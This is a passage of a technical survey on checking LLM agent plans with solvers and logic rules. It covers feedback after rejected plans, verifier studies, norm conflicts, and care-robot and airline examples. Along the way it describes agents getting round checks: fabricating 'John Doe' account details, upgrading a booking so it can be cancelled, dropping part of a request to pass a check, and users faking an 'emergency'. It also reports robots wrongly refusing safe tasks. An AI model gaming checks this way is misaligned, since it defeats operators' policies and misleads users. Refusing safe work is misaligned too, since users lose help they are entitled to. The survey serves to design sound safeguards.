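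Defenders of penalties can reply that the weights only rank plans. The norm still forbids the action, and the system can report which rule the agent broke so that someone can follow up. The most serious norms can remain hard constraints, as N1 does above. When every available plan violates some norm, a planner without penalties cannot choose a minor violation over a serious one.

This reply is convincing when no compliant plan exists. It is weaker when a compliant plan exists but is slower, as in the town, where the car had a lawful route. The emergency is then the only justification for breaking rules. In Tummala and Inclezan's framework, a human controller or other outside authority should declare the emergency, since an agent that could declare its own could excuse almost anything. If a language model inferred the emergency mode from a conversation, any customer could trigger it by writing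 "this is an emergency".

An airline agent can almost always refuse a request, so it has little need for penalties for N1 and N2. Penalties are more useful for N3, when the mail tool fails after the cancellation and the agent must choose among imperfect ways to finish.

### Tests with language models

None of the experiments on penalties used a language-model planner. Clingo produced every plan in Tummala and Inclezan's tests. Gupta and colleagues offer worked examples. Engesser and Ciabattoni offer definitions and proofs, as do Yang and colleagues, who mention language models only as an optional aid for writing the rules.

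*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) uses language models to answer questions about policies. Claude Opus 4.7 translates a policy into an answer set program, a language model extracts the facts of each case without access to the full policy, and Clingo computes the outcome. Some of the translated policies have known gaps, and a missing exception would make the program reject people who qualify.

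*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) comes closest to a test with agents. It uses answer set rules to decide whether an agent may call a tool. Ravindran and Deochake tested the rules on 20 scenarios they wrote themselves, without a live agent making plans. Some scenarios had several steps, such as reading private data and then sending something over the network. The logic program judged all 20 correctly, but so did ordinary Python code and a language model given the same facts and policy. Because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together, the perfect scores mainly show that all three versions implemented the intended policy.

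The methods did differ in a second test, on whether to admit a tool. With the fullest evidence, the logic program and the language model each wrongly rejected two of eight harmless tools and admitted one of eight malicious ones. The Python code rejected all the malicious tools but also five of the harmless ones. It used risk scores where the logic program used explicit rules, so the difference may come from the policy's design more than from the programming language. The argument for logic programs is that people can easily add and review exceptions, which neither test measured.

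## Turning a rejection into a better plan

When a plan fails a check, the designer decides how much of the result to pass back to the language model. A bare refusal is easy to produce but doesn't identify the problem, while a fuller report takes work to build and helps only if the model can use it. Several recent experiments changed only the report and kept the checker the same, which provides some direct evidence of how much the report matters.

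### Five ways to report a rejection

Take the first draft plan for booking A, which looks up the booking, cancels it and finishes. The software could report the N2 failure in any of these ways:

| Feedback | What the language model receives |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | The plan is invalid. |
| Broken rule | The plan breaks N2: cancel only if the booking is at most 24 hours old or business class. |
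| Unsat core | These cannot all be true: N2, age = 30, cabin = economy, cancel. |
| Counterexample run | look up A (age 30, economy) → cancel A → finish |
| Causal explanation with a suggested repair | Step 2 breaks N2 because booking A is 30 hours old and in economy. Leave the booking in place and explain the refusal to the customer. |

The refusal alone doesn't show whether the problem is the cancellation or the missing confirmation. Naming the broken rule shows which it is, and the unsatisfiable core adds the relevant facts. For a plan without branches, a counterexample run adds little to the core. It is more useful when a fault affects only some bookings, as in the earlier Python plan that never checked whether anyone had flown.

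Designers can't always choose between a core and a counterexample, because a failed "can comply" check yields a core and a failed "must comply" check yields a counterexample.

Neither output contains a repair. Someone has to write a suggestion for each rule, or software has to search for one. Sankar and colleagues built a search that tries other argument values for a rejected call and returns one only with a proof that the policy allows it. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the search can reduce a proposed spend from 70 to 40, provided the task permits a smaller amount. On recorded denials from the airline, retail and telecoms tests, it repaired 88 of the 252 that were due to argument values, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. The agents in the experiments never received these repairs. The cancellation of booking A has no such repair, because a different booking number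 would cancel a different trip.

### Detailed reports against bare refusals

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, tested causal explanations on a simulated household robot. Their checker simulates the plan step by step and uses a logical reasoner to test whether the kitchen has entered a state that the safety rules define as dangerous. If so, the planner receives a diagnostic report that identifies the step, rule and objects involved, explains the cause and suggests a correction. The report also includes an instruction to abort if no safe plan exists. In one example, the robot plans to microwave soup in a metal pot. After the report, it pours the soup into a glass bowl before heating it.

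On 210 kitchen tasks with Gemini 2.5 as the planner, the robot met its goals in 77.3% of tasks when the planner received the full report and 63.4% when it was told only that the plan was invalid. The robot wrongly refused 20.2% of safe tasks with the report and 33.0% without it. No hazardous action got through in either case, because both used the same checker.

Two other versions help explain the gain. When Wu and colleagues put all the safety rules in the prompt and used no checker, the robot met its goals in 70.5% of tasks, though 0.9% of its plans were hazardous. Much of a report's benefit may therefore come from giving the planner a rule it lacked. In another version, the planner got one diagnostic report and one retry, which brought the success rate to 76.8%. But only tasks the planner had failed were retried, including safe tasks it had wrongly refused, and a deployed system could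 not identify which refusals were wrong.

The planner also has to be good enough to use the report. With Qwen-72B, the full system raised the share of tasks in which the goals were met from 32.0% to 47.6%. With Qwen-7B, the robot met no goals and refused nearly every safe task. All of these tests used a hand-checked description of the kitchen, so the reports were never based on a wrong fact.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in systems that combine several machines, such as trucks, drones and robot arms. A language model writes a plan and a set of requirements in signal temporal logic, which can express distances, speeds and time limits. A separate tool then searches for movements that carry out the plan and meet the requirements. If the search fails, the report identifies the cause, such as a violated requirement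 or two parallel tasks that need the same robot arm.

The researchers compared this report with a message saying only that an error had occurred, and with a version that stopped at the first failed search. They used seven scenes with four missions each, and ran each mission five times with every combination of three language models and four system versions, for 1,680 runs in total. A run counted as a success only if the result also satisfied the original English request.

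| Model | No replanning | Bare error message | Detailed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 63.6% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.1% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 50.0% | 58.6% | 81.4% |

The added detail helped GPT-5 and Qwen more than twice as much as the chance to try again, while DeepSeek gained more from the chance to try again. This split is rough because the bare-message version also removed detail from an earlier check that compares the plan with the requirements. The fourth version, which dropped that early check altogether, lowered GPT-5's score by 14 points and the other two models' scores by about 3 points each.

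On customer-service tasks, the effect looks much smaller. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, comparing a bare denial with one that named the broken rule and added a hint. The agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions with the fuller message and 5.5% with the bare one. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.13). Four of the five models improved, but the largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%.

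The difference likely has two causes. The customer-service agents already had the whole policy in their prompts, so they rarely learned a new rule from the message. Also, many denied calls, like the cancellation of booking A, have no permitted substitute, whereas a robot can usually find another bowl.

### Which details help

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested increasingly detailed feedback. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and used Z3 to check each answer against formalized safety requirements. The model got 55.4% right with no feedback and 58.5% with a generic rejection. Naming the violated requirements raised this to 80.0%, and adding a counterexample raised it to 98.5% (64 of 65).

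The generic rejection increased the number of correct answers by two, adding the rule increased it by fourteen more, and adding the counterexample by another twelve. Counterexamples probably help less with plans, because a plan can go wrong in far more ways than an answer in this test. Each answer could use only a short list of variables, so one counterexample ruled out many of the wrong answers.

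A rejection without an explanation can also lead a model to change something that was correct. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) gives an example in which a language model translates an unsolvable graph-coloring problem into an answer set program. When the feedback said only that there was no answer set, the model weakened a correct constraint and returned an invalid coloring. When the feedback was a minimal core, the model identified the constraint as correct, kept it, and correctly reported that the problem had no solution. An airline agent can't edit N2, but if a language model also supplies the facts, it could avoid the rejection by reporting a different age. This is another reason to take the age from the database.

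An unsatisfiable core may include only one of several broken norms, so an agent can waste an attempt on a partial repair. In one test in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026), a second conflict appeared only after the system had repaired the first. A verifier that reports every broken norm at once avoids this problem.

The position of the message in the conversation also matters. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested 13 open models on the same tool errors, varying where the error appeared and whether the failed exchange stayed in the context. Keeping the failed exchange and adding a new user turn stopped a Llama model from giving up, but this arrangement was not the best for every model. A team therefore has to test its messages on the model it plans to use.

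All of this assumes that the feedback is right. *GNNVerifier* (2026) trains a neural network to find faults in plans. On one dataset, feedback from a weakened version of the network cut plan accuracy from 41.2% to 33.0%, so the planner would have done better with no verifier. A solver's logic is more dependable, but a report based on a misread date would mislead the agent in the same way.

### Feedback or another attempt

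A model that replans gets another attempt, which can help even if the feedback is useless, so some impressive results are hard to interpret. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) raised an agent's completion rate on 100 simulated household tasks from 47% to 72%. Its checker tests each action against LTL rules. When an action breaks a rule, the GPT-4.1 agent is told which one and picks another action. A second language model reads the records of finished runs and writes new rules, such as one against crafting a second wooden pickaxe in Minecraft.

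On the household tasks, the second model worked only on tasks the agent had failed, for up to two rounds. The agent without LogicGuard apparently got no extra rounds, so part of the 25-point gain may come from repeated attempts. In Minecraft, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the average number of actions needed to mine a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8. Those averages come from five runs at most. The study did not test a bare refusal, and its rules were written by a language model, mainly to save the agent effort. The study provides evidence that temporal rules can steer an agent, but little evidence about which report works best or about compliance with norms that people have set.

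A fairer comparison gives the model the same number of fresh attempts without feedback. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) made this comparison for plans in uncertain environments. With the same cap on attempts, the share of test cases with a verified plan was about 14 percentage points higher with verifier feedback than with fresh attempts. The paper also cites two earlier studies in which fresh attempts did just as well as feedback on tasks without randomness. Fresh attempts are easy to test, so a team should try them before building elaborate feedback reports.

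### Repairs that pass for the wrong reason

A repaired plan can satisfy every formula and still not do what the user asked. Dai and colleagues describe a mission in which two trucks must drive at the same time. After a report that the trucks would collide, the language model sometimes sent them one after the other. The new plan was safe and passed the check, but it dropped part of the request. With GPT-5, the system produced a feasible plan in 91.4% of runs but met the original request in only 87.9%.

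Suppose a customer asks the airline to cancel booking A and book a cheaper flight. After the checker rejects the cancellation, the agent might delete that step and still book the cheaper flight. N1, N2 and N3 allow this, but the customer ends up paying for two trips. Also checking the plan against the user's request, as CaMeLoT does, could catch the omission.

A detailed explanation also shows the agent what would pass. If the agent learns from the report that N2 blocks the cancellation because the booking is in economy, it could upgrade booking A to business class and then cancel it. N2 permits this, but the airline may not have intended to allow it. None of these experiments measured how often explanations lead to such workarounds.

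### How many attempts to allow

Early repairs produce most of the improvement. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) has a language model translate planning problems into a formal language and allows up to five repairs, each based on the solver's latest diagnosis. The first translation was correct in 46.2% of cases. After one to five repairs, the share correct rose to 56.5%, 63.5%, 67.5%, 69.3% and 70.8%, so the first two repairs accounted for about 70% of the gain. The first repair fixed 19% of the cases that were still wrong, but the fifth fixed only 5%. By then, the model probably couldn't fix most of the remaining cases.

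The robot in Wu and colleagues' study needed only 1.1 rounds of feedback on average for the tasks it completed safely, so a limit of two or three repairs seems reasonable. An agent can stop sooner if the solver returns the same unsatisfiable core twice, because the agent is repeating its mistake. More attempts won't help if the norms conflict with each other.

Published retry limits are not always comparable. Dai and colleagues allow three rounds, each with up to three drafts of the plan and four drafts of its details, which permits up to 21 model calls but only three searches for feasible movements.

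Allowing many attempts also weakens the check when the formulas have gaps. Suppose no compliant plan exists, and each draft has an independent 2% chance of breaking the policy in a way the formulas miss. The chance that a noncompliant plan passes is 2% with one attempt, about 6% with three and about 18% with ten.

### When the attempts run out

The simplest fallback is to stop. Wu and colleagues' system rejects the task, and Dai and colleagues' system returns a failure report. Stopping preserves the guarantee for safety properties because every action that ran had passed the check. But stopping can leave a duty unmet, such as the confirmation under N3, unless the check covered the whole plan before the first action.

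Handing the case to a person has the same effect on the agent's own actions, but the proof doesn't cover what the person does next. The person should also get the reason for the rejection. Otherwise, a staff member facing an insistent customer may cancel booking A.

He et al. run the best partly verified plan under a runtime monitor. This gives up the proof about the whole plan but still protects N1 and N2. However, the agent may find out halfway through that it can't finish the task lawfully.

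The last option is to let the final proposal run. This removes the guarantee for that action after the model has already failed at least once. *AgentVisor* (2026), a defense against prompt injection, gives the model a structured record of what was wrong, allows one revision and executes the revised call immediately. The paper reports that one correction was enough in the vast majority of cases, but nothing stops a bad revision from running.

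LogicGuard has a less obvious version of this fallback, which deletes a rule once the agent has triggered it more than a set number of times. This makes sense when the rule is a tip for saving effort and turns out to be too strict. But if the airline treated N2 this way, an agent could cancel booking A by trying enough times.

### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) reports the least encouraging results on blocking and replanning. Its verifier was a prompted language model, not a solver. The researchers ran 2,970 episodes on the airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench, with two small open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B) and three runs of each combination.

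They compared three designs. In the simplest, the model calls tools directly. In the other two, the same model also acts as a planner and as a verifier that approves or rejects each proposed action. One verifier gets only general instructions, and the other also gets the policy's procedural rules. After a rejection, the model sees the verifier's criticism and tries again. If the verifier rejects three proposals in a row, the system accepts the last one so the episode can continue.

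A separate script then audited every episode for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, acting without the customer's explicit confirmation, and using made-up data. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the safe success rate:

| Model and domain | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
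| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the forbidden proposals, but safe success stayed below 5% in all but one cell. Sah and colleagues conclude that agents can't find a compliant alternative even when verifiers spot the violation. The share of episodes that succeeded after an intervention ranged from about 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero on retail tasks. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simple design, which is the "tax" in the title.

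One of the successful recoveries closely resembles booking A. A customer says he booked ten hours ago and wants to cancel, but the record shows an economy booking more than 24 hours old with no insurance. The agent tries to refund it, and the verifier rejects the refund, citing the cancellation policy. The agent then explains the refusal to the customer, still refuses when he insists, and transfers him to a person.

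The figures do not show that verification caused the poor results. Safe success was just as low without a verifier, and overall success barely changed. Episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither, so these models failed most tasks whether or not the verifier blocked them. Some recovery rates are also based on very few cases, such as the 0% rate for GPT-OSS-20B after safety rejections in retail, which comes from three cases.

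Accepting the third proposal did not cause the low rate of safe success either. Only 28 episodes had three rejections in a row, and only one of those succeeded, but the table implies that nearly 290 episodes with a verifier succeeded but included a violation. The verifier must have approved almost all of the calls that caused these violations, so the 94% figure probably covers fewer kinds of violation than the audit does.

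The policy verifier's instructions suggest a gap in its checks, because they say to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The audit found made-up data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. In one, from the design without a verifier, a customer is reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searches for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gets into an account. Under its instructions, the policy verifier would have approved this search.

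### What carries over to solver-based checks

A solver given the same instruction as a formula would also approve the John Doe search, so an extra norm is needed. Sah and colleagues propose blocking any identifier the agent has not retrieved earlier in the session. For customer searches, the rule would also have to accept details the customer has given. A program can enforce this without a language model by keeping a list of the values that have appeared so far.

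Much of the token use in the Verifier Tax study should not carry over to a solver, because the study's planner and verifier read the conversation at every turn, even when there was nothing to block. A solver uses no tokens, although a language model that extracts facts for it does, and so does every new draft after a rejection. Accepting the third proposal is a design choice that no solver requires. When Sah and colleagues counted the episodes where this happened as failures instead, only one result changed, so the choice gave up the guarantee for almost no benefit.

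Recovering from a block is still hard with formal checking, since a proof that an action is forbidden doesn't produce a better one. With the formal checker that Sankar and colleagues built, small models recovered from fewer than one in ten denials, even when they received the rule and a hint. But low recovery doesn't have to lower the success rate much. Agents that received feedback from the checker succeeded 70.9% of the time, compared with 72.7% for agents without it, and the checker let no forbidden call through. The hand-coded checks that Reddy and colleagues tested even raised success on airline tasks, because a blocked call leaves the database unchanged and the agent can still reach the right outcome.

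Recovery also depends on the model and the help it gets. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found that blocking alone could prevent an unsafe action but leave the task unfinished. Trusted guidance on how to continue substantially raised completion for some models. *The Verifier Tax* tested models of 9 and 20 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the agents a company would now deploy, so its recovery rates are probably lower than current systems would achieve.

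## When no plan satisfies every norm

When an agent runs out of attempts, it may be a poor planner, or there may be no plan that satisfies every norm. Every draft fails the check in both cases. Better feedback can help a poor planner, but not an agent whose norms contradict each other.

### Four causes

There are four possible causes:

- The norms contradict each other in every case they cover. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a policy under which all employees get vacation days and no employees do.
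- The norms conflict only in some situations. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) has a window that ought to be closed if it rains and open if the sun shines. These norms conflict only during a sunshower.
- The norms are consistent, but nobody can do the task within them. Cancelling booking A is such a task.
- A compliant plan exists, but the planner hasn't found it.

The airline's three norms don't conflict, so suppose the airline adds a privacy rule, N4: never email a customer who has opted out of messages. If an agent cancels an opted-out customer's booking, N3 requires an email and N4 forbids it.

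A solver can separate the four causes if the agent's actions are left open. Instead of testing one plan, it searches for any sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, that satisfies the input. The queries go in this order:

| Input to the solver | Meaning of "unsat" |
|---|---|
| Tool model and facts | The facts or the tool model are wrong |
| Norms, tool model and an event that triggers one norm | Nobody can obey the norms once this event occurs |
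| Norms, tool model and facts | The norms conflict in this situation |
| Norms, tool model, facts and task | Nobody can do the task within the norms |

If every query returns "sat", a compliant plan exists that the planner did not find. The values the solver returns describe such a plan, although they may depend on an assumed value for a missing fact.

Without the triggering event, the second query can miss a contradiction. If both vacation rules are written with "for every employee", they are true of a company with no employees, so a solver would report them as consistent. Adding an employee to the input exposes the contradiction.

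Doing nothing satisfies any prohibition, so the third query can fail only when some duty is already in force. For booking A, the third query returns "sat", but the fourth returns "unsat" because of N2. For an opted-out customer with an unflown, ten-hour-old booking, the fourth query also fails, but the unsat core contains N3 and N4, so the obstacle is a conflict between norms. If the agent has already cancelled that booking, even the third query fails.

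When the fourth query fails, it is worth rerunning without the norms. If it still fails, the task is impossible even for an agent that ignores the policy, perhaps because the flight the customer wants is full.

An "unsat" result rules out only plans up to the chosen length, and a timeout doesn't show whether a plan exists. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, gave the solver Z3 up to 30 minutes for each of 1,180 travel requests that had solutions. Z3 ran out of time on 1.3% of them. Software that treated those timeouts as "unsat" would have wrongly told customers that their trips were impossible.

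### How a contradiction spreads

A contradiction about one matter can corrupt a solver's verdict on everything else. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* has an example with two rules about leave. One makes full-time employees eligible, and the other makes anyone with six months' service or less ineligible. For a full-time employee who joined three months ago, both "eligible" and "not eligible" follow. From these, a solver can derive any statement q in two lines:

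```
1. eligible,                          so  eligible or q
2. not eligible, and eligible or q,   so  q
```

Here q could be "the agent may pay this employee a year's salary". The rules don't mention salaries, but the derivation is valid.

When the input is contradictory, the solver returns "unsat" whatever the software adds, so a satisfiability check blocks every action and an entailment check approves every action. The first failure is a nuisance that users will quickly report, but the second is more dangerous because the agent appears to be working well.

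The safeguard is to test the rules and facts for consistency before adding the action or the negated conclusion. With the declarations omitted, the test for the leave policy is:

```
(assert (=> full_time eligible))
(assert (=> (<= tenure 6) (not eligible)))
(check-sat)              ; sat

(assert full_time)
(assert (= tenure 3))
(check-sat)              ; unsat: trust no verdict
```

The first check passes because the solver can choose a part-time employee or one with longer service. Testing the rules only once, when someone writes them, would miss this contradiction, so the software has to repeat the test with the facts of each case.

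AWS recommends merging the two rules into one that makes full-time employees eligible after more than six months. This removes the contradiction, but the merged rule doesn't determine whether the new employee is eligible, so a "can comply" check would accept a claim that she is. Keeping the second rule alongside the merged one prevents this.

Violation flags also prevent a contradiction between norms from making every statement provable, because each norm defines a flag instead of being assumed true. If the norms contradict each other, at least one flag is true whatever the agent does. An entailment check then cannot prove compliance, so it blocks the action. Engesser and Ciabattoni get a similar result by treating "r is obligatory" and "r is forbidden" as separate basic statements. Both can then be true without inconsistency, although the agent still has to choose between them.

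### A fall and a fire

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, work through a conflict between two rules for a care robot. The robot helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The rules are written in SLEEC, a language for people without technical training, such as lawyers and ethicists. In plain English:

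- R2: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes. If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the robot detects a fall at minute 0 and the person does not assent. R3 forbids a call from minute 0 to minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute s, R2 requires a call between s and s + 2. For an alarm after the fall, the robot cannot obey both rules if the whole of the second interval lies inside the first:

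s ≥ 0 and s + 2 ≤ 4, so 0 ≤ s ≤ 2

The rules therefore conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. This includes exactly two minutes, because time limits in SLEEC include their last moment. The paper's text says the rules conflict up to three minutes after the fall, and it gives the length of the ban as three minutes, although the table of rules has four. Under the rules in the table, an alarm at minute 3 still lets the robot call between minutes 4 and 5.

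The alarm can also sound before the fall. If it sounds up to two minutes before and the robot has not yet called, the ban covers the rest of the robot's two minutes.

Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute. This resolves the conflict for every alarm after the fall, because the robot has two minutes to call and the ban ends sooner. A small gap remains for earlier alarms. If the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot hasn't called by then, the call is due 30 seconds after the fall, while the ban still applies. A robot that calls immediately avoids this. The paper also describes a runtime safeguard that gives the smoke alarm priority over the ban, which would cover the gap, but the revised rules don't include that priority.

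R3 has another fault, separate from any conflict with R2. An unconscious person can't assent, so the original rule forbids a call for four minutes and doesn't require one afterwards. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive. To check this, the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognizing whether the person replies.

### Checking the rules before use

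Calinescu and colleagues find these faults with two kinds of tool. One uses a model checker to compare rules in pairs, and the other uses a satisfiability solver on the whole set. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, describe the second. Most of its checks need a single query:

| Fault | Input to the solver | Result that reveals the fault |
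|---|---|---|
| Permanent conflict | All the rules, and an event that triggers one of them | unsat |
| Redundancy | All the other rules, and a violation of this one | unsat |
| Over-restrictiveness | All the rules, and something the system should be able to do | unsat |
| Insufficiency | All the rules, and something the system should never do | sat |

The airline's rules have two of these faults. With N4 added, they are over-restrictive, because an opted-out customer can never cancel, even ten minutes after booking. They are also insufficient, because they let a stranger cancel someone else's business-class booking. The last two checks depend on people listing the outcomes they want to allow or prevent, so the solver can't find a fault that involves an outcome nobody listed.

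The care robot's revised rules fail the insufficiency check too. Suppose a person on the floor refuses help and then loses consciousness. SLEEC evaluates a rule's conditions when its trigger occurs, so the later loss of consciousness doesn't change which part of R3 applies. No rule requires a call unless the robot registers the person on the floor again.

Conflicts that arise only in some situations are harder to find. The solver has to look for a history after which every possible continuation breaks a rule, which an ordinary satisfiability query can't express. Because a SLEEC time limit is an unbroken interval, Feng and colleagues' tool can instead look for a required interval that forbidden intervals cover completely, as in the calculation for the fall and the fire. The method misses some conflicts that arise through chains of rules, so finding no conflict doesn't prove that none exist.

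It is useful to check the whole set because three rules can be impossible to obey together when any two are fine. Here is one of their examples in airline terms:

- After a complaint, open a ticket within 5 hours.
- After opening a ticket, email the customer within 5 hours.
- After a complaint, do not email the customer for 10 hours.

An agent that receives a complaint can obey any two of these norms, but not all three. To obey all three, it would have to open a ticket by hour 5 and therefore send an email by hour 10, while the ban on email is still in force.

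Conflicts need fixing first because they can hide the other faults. Under these rules, no permitted history contains a complaint, so a further rule about complaints would look redundant, and the solver would report that the rules prevent any misconduct towards a customer who complains.

The researchers tested the tool on nine systems, including care robots, a self-driving car and a hospital triage assistant. Eight people, among them a lawyer, an ethicist and a psychologist, had written 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool took less than a minute per system. It found no permanent conflicts, 20 situational conflicts, eight redundancies, two cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 real cases of insufficiency. It also raised six false alarms about insufficiency. The rule writers were coauthors of the paper but did not help develop the tool.

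The manual review probably explains the lack of permanent conflicts. Each situational conflict involved two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the system could observe. People reading a list of rules would easily miss such conflicts. When the writers fixed the faults, 60% of their changes added a rule and only 10% removed one, so the rule sets grew.

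A solver also needs information about which actions exclude each other. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must both mute notifications and send the user a warning when its battery is low. Without it, the solver treats the two actions as unrelated and finds no conflict. GPT-4 correctly suggested that they contradict each other. Because a language model can also suggest false relations, the system filters the suggestions for logical consistency before people review them.

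### Infeasible travel requests

If the norms are consistent but the task is impossible, changing the task may help. Hao and colleagues built an early system for this in 2024, in which GPT-4 turned a travel request into code for Z3. If Z3 returned "unsat", GPT-4 received the unsat core, looked up more information and suggested a change. In one example, the core showed that the first leg, from St. Petersburg to Rockford, had no valid flight. GPT-4 searched for cities with a flight and suggested one of them. The user could agree, refuse or state a preference, and the system then ran the solver again.

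The researchers tested this on 39 impossible requests for international Christmas trips and 12 for trips within the United States. One simulated customer accepted every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the airline. A repair counted as successful if it led to a feasible plan within the allowed number of rounds.

| Version | International (39) | United States (12) |
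|---|---|---|
| Full system, 10 rounds | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Full system, 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| No unsat core | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| User answers only yes or no | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| No solver, one round | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The last row exaggerates the value of the solver, because the version without it got only one round. The effect of the unsat core is clearer. It added 15 points on the international requests and five on the 12 others, which are too few for a five-point difference to mean much. On the international requests, the system succeeded 90% of the time with the user who always agreed but only 59% of the time with the user who would not change the budget. Some of those requests may have had no solution within the budget.

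Even the most agreeable user did not always get a plan. Of the 39 international requests, 27 were impossible for more than one reason, so one change was often not enough.

### Priority, relaxation and refusal

Hao and colleagues could let users relax any constraint because almost all the constraints were the users' own preferences, such as a budget or a favorite airline. The airline, however, sets N2, the 24-hour rule. Most customers would agree to ignore it if an agent asked, but their agreement would not make the cancellation compliant.

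A system can record who may relax each constraint, and let the agent suggest changes only to constraints that the person in the conversation controls. In the unsat core for booking A, the customer controls only the request to cancel. The booking's age is a fact, so nobody can relax it. An exception to N2 must come from someone the airline has authorized, through a channel that the customer can't imitate by typing in the chat.

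Some norms protect one person, who may be able to waive them. The opted-out customer can agree to receive one email. The person on the floor can agree to an emergency call, and R3 already includes this waiver. One person's consent is not enough to waive R2, because a fire also endangers the neighbors. The airline may be unable to waive a norm that comes from law, even if both sides want to.

When nobody present can relax the norm, the agent should usually refuse. The airline policy in the original τ-bench, reproduced in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), requires the agent to deny requests that break the policy. It allows a transfer to a person only if the request is outside the scope of the agent's actions, so the agent cannot use a transfer to get around N2. *PolicyGuide* (2026) classes some τ²-bench tasks as policy violations, which the agent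 must refuse. A system that kept relaxing constraints until it found a plan would fail these tasks.

Refusal is safe only if inaction breaks no norm. It works for booking A but not for the robot in a fire, where silence breaks R2. It also resolves the conflict between N3 and N4 poorly, because customers who opted out would lose a right that the airline meant them to have.

A priority between norms suits these cases. The airline could decide that confirmations are exempt from the opt-out and write that into N4. A priority works without anyone present, which matters when a call is due in two minutes. But someone has to foresee the conflict, and the priority then applies every time, even when the smoke comes from burnt toast. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) includes priorities among norms in the system that supervises a learning agent. When no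 action complies, the supervisor falls back on scoring actions by how much of the norm system they violate, much like the penalties discussed earlier.

If there is time, asking a person is better for conflicts that nobody foresaw. The rules should also change in response to the answer, because the same conflict will probably return. When the people writing the rules can't agree on which value comes first, Calinescu and colleagues recommend negotiation. If that fails, they regard cancelling the project as a good outcome.

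### Duties after a violation

Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only because someone has broken a norm. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds one in Article 20 of the Act, which requires corrective action when a high-risk AI system doesn't meet certain requirements.

Suppose the airline has a similar duty: if anyone cancels a flown booking, reinstate it. Leaving out the timing, N1 and the new duty are

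¬(cancel ∧ flown)
(cancel ∧ flown) → reinstate

If N1 is a hard constraint, the condition of the second formula can never be true, so the formula follows from N1 and adds nothing. The redundancy check described above would flag it, and an engineer might delete it. If a clerk then cancels a flown booking by mistake, the solver's input becomes inconsistent, as in the earlier complaint example, just when the second formula's duty should apply.

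*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains the problem in terms of possible worlds. Standard deontic logic separates ideal worlds, in which everyone obeys every norm, from the rest. After the wrongful cancellation, no available world is ideal, whether or not the agent reinstates the booking. The logic therefore needs at least three levels: the booking was never cancelled, it was cancelled and reinstated, or it was cancelled and not reinstated.

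Violation flags can represent these levels. One flag records the wrongful cancellation and another a failure to reinstate the booking. Once the first flag is true, the system requires only that the second stay false, and the solver can find a plan that reinstates the booking. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that, with weights, breaking both norms has a higher total penalty than breaking only the first, whatever positive weights the designer chooses.

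The agent still shouldn't cancel any more flown bookings. The system can treat past steps as facts and keep N1 as a hard constraint on future steps. With unrolling, this means asserting N1 only from the current step onwards.

SLEEC offers a simpler option, the keyword "otherwise". A rule can require a robot to examine a patient within 30 minutes, otherwise to visit the patient within another five. The airline could write N3 this way, with a phone call as the fallback if the email doesn't go out in time. But the fallback counts as compliance, so an agent that never tries to send the email and then phones has still obeyed the rule. "Otherwise" therefore suits acceptable substitutes better than remedies for wrongdoing. In the normalized form of the language, it can follow only a required action, so it can't attach a remedy directly to a prohibition such as N1.

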